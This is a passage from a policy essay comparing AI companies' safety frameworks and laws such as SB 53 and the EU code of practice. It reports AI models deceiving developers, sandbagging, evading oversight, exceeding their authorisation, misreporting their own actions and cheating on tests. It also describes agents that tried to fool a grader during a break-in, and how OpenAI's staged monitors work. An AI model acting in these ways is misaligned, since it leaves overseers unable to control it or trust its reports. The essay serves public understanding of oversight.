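Google DeepMind's list largely follows the 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues, which addressed misuse and misalignment but left mistakes to ordinary engineering and left structural risks to other institutions. Structural risks appear in the newer framework only as something AI-driven research could make worse.

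None of the frameworks covers a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager, although the companies do work on such harms. OpenAI's *Safety* news page, for example, lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from 30 October 2026. But leaving these harms out of the frameworks matters, because the frameworks are what oblige a company to hold a model back. OpenAI issued the current version of its framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began to release the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and none of the framework's thresholds would have stopped that update.

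Manipulation is an exception. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion out of its own framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company would handle it through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The EU's code of practice has since made harmful manipulation a risk that companies must assess, but OpenAI probably still thinks that monitoring a product in use is a better remedy than testing the model beforehand, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would.

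### Misalignment, insiders and rivals

A threshold for misalignment is harder to write than one for weapons. A company can test whether a model knows how to grow a virus, but a model that intends to deceive its developers might behave well during the test. Google DeepMind therefore looks for abilities that a deceptive model would need. A model reaches the threshold when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

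Anthropic's threshold depends on an AI system's position as well as its abilities. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a system could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

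OpenAI's framework takes a narrower approach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, points out that hacking ability was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. This makes some sense, because an agent that can't hack has trouble escaping. However, a model can mislead its developers about its work without being able to hack. OpenAI listed two relevant dangers, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, as research subjects, so they had no thresholds yet.

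The frameworks differ most on developer misuse. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers make sure that even malicious insiders, explicitly including the chief executive, can't use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to keep records of all its important AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems. Google DeepMind also considers misuse by insiders, but judges that ordinary controls such as background checks are enough for the weapons, hacking and manipulation abilities it covers. Background checks seem to offer little protection against a senior person who becomes malicious after being hired.

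Google DeepMind's framework also has a gap, which looks more serious after the Hugging Face break-in. Its safeguards against misaligned behaviour apply when the company releases a model or puts it to high-risk use internally, but the framework doesn't require them for further development. The company would decide whether a test like the one OpenAI was running in July counted as high-risk internal use or development.

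This freedom to decide weakens all the frameworks as protection against negligence. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes several of the changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Companies can also rewrite the rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its framework since May 2024, and Anthropic has published nine of its own since September 2023.

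Anthropic made one substantial change, to its commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

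This is the structural argument again, and it has some merit, but it also weakens the promise when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's commitment is firmer if it has clear evidence of a significant lead. In that case, it says it would delay development until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. Google DeepMind makes a similar allowance for competition. In deciding whether a release is acceptable, it may consider that another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

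Anthropic promises to say publicly when its models pose significant risks, even if rival models pose them too. It also promises an outside review of a risk report if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the published version of the report leaves out important information.

### Computing power, training runs and releases

The resources a company gives up for safety work are better evidence of its priorities than its promises. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find out, within four years, how to align AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. In May 2024 both men resigned and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his staff had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team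 never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years. If the company's total later grew tenfold, it could have kept the promise in full with 2% of the new total. OpenAI never published an account of how it used its chips, so outsiders could learn about the shortfall only from former employees or others willing to talk to journalists. The eight states that sued in October 2026 now cite the unfulfilled promise against the company.

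OpenAI now monitors its models, which it had not done in the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. If an experiment uses 100 chips to run agents, about 20 more run the monitors. The 20% matches the figure in OpenAI's old pledge by coincidence, and monitoring doesn't fulfil that pledge, which was for research.

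The monitoring works in stages to save computing power. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the whole sequence of actions. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI also delayed some of its work. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many other experiments stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI took these steps because of the break-in and early signs that the Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It was therefore responding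 to both misalignment and the danger of misuse, and it said it would have to extend its own framework.

OpenAI's next decision is the clearest evidence that misalignment alone can hold up a product. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

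Those are faults in how a model tends to behave, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's published framework concern what a model is able to do, so the company apparently stopped the release for reasons its framework didn't require it to consider. In April 2025 it had released the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, but in 2026 it had tests for the fault and acted on the results.

It is less clear how much this shows about OpenAI's priorities. The company was under investigation in several states, and it would have looked terrible if it had released a model that had failed its alignment tests and the model had then attacked somebody. The sacrifice was also fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and went on to cheat less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. Fear of lawsuits and sincere concern about misalignment may both have led to the same decision, and outsiders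 can't easily separate them.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. This seems right even if one trusts OpenAI's present managers, because the next decision might come when the company is short of money or behind a rival, and no law would force it to make the same choice.

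OpenAI has also made itself easier to hold to account. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published twelve days before the cancelled release, sets out how the company will disclose such behaviour and comes with six reports covering the previous six months. Each such report makes similar harm more foreseeable for OpenAI and its competitors.

Anthropic went further in some ways, without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

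The two main decisions each address a different danger at the stage where it begins. A misaligned model can do harm as soon as it has tools, as an OpenAI model did in a test, so it makes sense to work on alignment before training. Most people who would misuse a model can't do so until they get access to it, so better filters can wait until just before release. Thieves and insiders are exceptions, which is one reason to improve security early. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranges its safeguards in a similar order: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once the public can use it.

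Misuse and misalignment may compete less than the argument over priorities suggests, because a company has to deal with both before it can sell a model. Work on the two still competes for staff and chips. A delay at a single company may not postpone dangerous capabilities by much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to put the median postponement from Anthropic's training delay at only two to three days.

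I know of no comparable delay to a frontier model for the sake of an everyday harm.

The nearest case to a company delaying a model because it flatters users is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew only after people had started using it. Such delays may get less publicity than others. Still, companies' safety frameworks give them a ready-made reason to delay a model that could help someone build a weapon or could go rogue, but not one that flatters users.

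### Laws that stop at catastrophe

Lawmakers mostly adopted the companies' list. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

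That definition covers both misuse and misalignment, but its thresholds exclude nearly every real case so far. Adam Raine's suicide and the shooting at Florida State University each had far fewer than 50 victims, and Grok's sexualised images harmed a huge number of people without killing anyone. The harm must also come from a "single incident". If a fault in a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes, they would probably count as 60 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

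Even the Hugging Face break-in fits poorly into SB 53's reporting rules. Because nobody was hurt, OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to fool a grader, but they had imagined it.

SB 53 penalizes one kind of negligence, a company's failure to follow its own published framework. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, even if no one has been harmed. But the law mostly lets companies choose their own safeguards, so a developer that follows a weak framework may be in less trouble than one that falls short of a strong one.

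New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach, and both take effect at the start of 2027. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor might well have noticed that OpenAI's monitors weren't running on some of its riskiest tests. But an auditor might not ask about age checks, since those have little to do with catastrophe.

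### Official bodies with a wider view

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other serious risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

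Europe's rules on incidents go further than California's. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice should report even a single death within ten days if its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within fifteen. A case like Raine's could require a report there, though the developer might dispute that its model led to the death. The AI Act also has separate rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, where a careless product can do a lot of damage without causing a catastrophe.

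The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, covers the widest range of risks and has no legal force. Under malicious use, it discusses fraud and fake images as well as weapons and hacking. Its chapter on malfunctions includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, such as an agent that makes mistakes or a chatbot that invents facts. The report also discusses lost jobs and people who become dependent on AI. A company's carelessness could contribute to almost any of these harms, but the report leaves governments to decide who should be held responsible for them.

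In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change mainly narrowed the institute's interest in everyday harms that are not crimes. Despite its new name, the institute still studies misalignment, and it has since published some of the best evidence that models cheat on tests. It has no power to stop a model's release.

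| Body or law | Misuse | Misalignment | Carelessness in everyday products |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | From fraud to biological weapons | Loss of control | Describes many of the harms, but binds nobody |
| EU code of practice | Weapons, hacking and manipulation | Loss of control | Partly, through reports of individual deaths and injuries |
| UK AI Security Institute | Weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse | Tests and research | Mostly outside its work |
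| California's SB 53 | Weapons, above the 50-person or $1 billion line | Crimes without human oversight and evading control, above the same line | No |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California | No |

Everyday products are still regulated despite the gaps in the last column. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and lets people injured by a violation sue. The states suing OpenAI rely heavily on consumer protection laws that are much older than chatbots. Governments have divided the work much as the companies have, with one set of rules for catastrophes and another for products.

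That division has some advantages. An expert on biological weapons may know little about teenagers, and a duty to prevent a short list of catastrophes is easier to enforce than a duty to prevent every harm. But some faults fall into both categories. Sycophancy looks like a product harm when it encourages a lonely user's delusions, and like misalignment when an agent tells its developers what they want to hear about its own safety. A regulator that looks only for misalignment might miss the many complaints about sycophancy toward users, which could be the earliest warning available.
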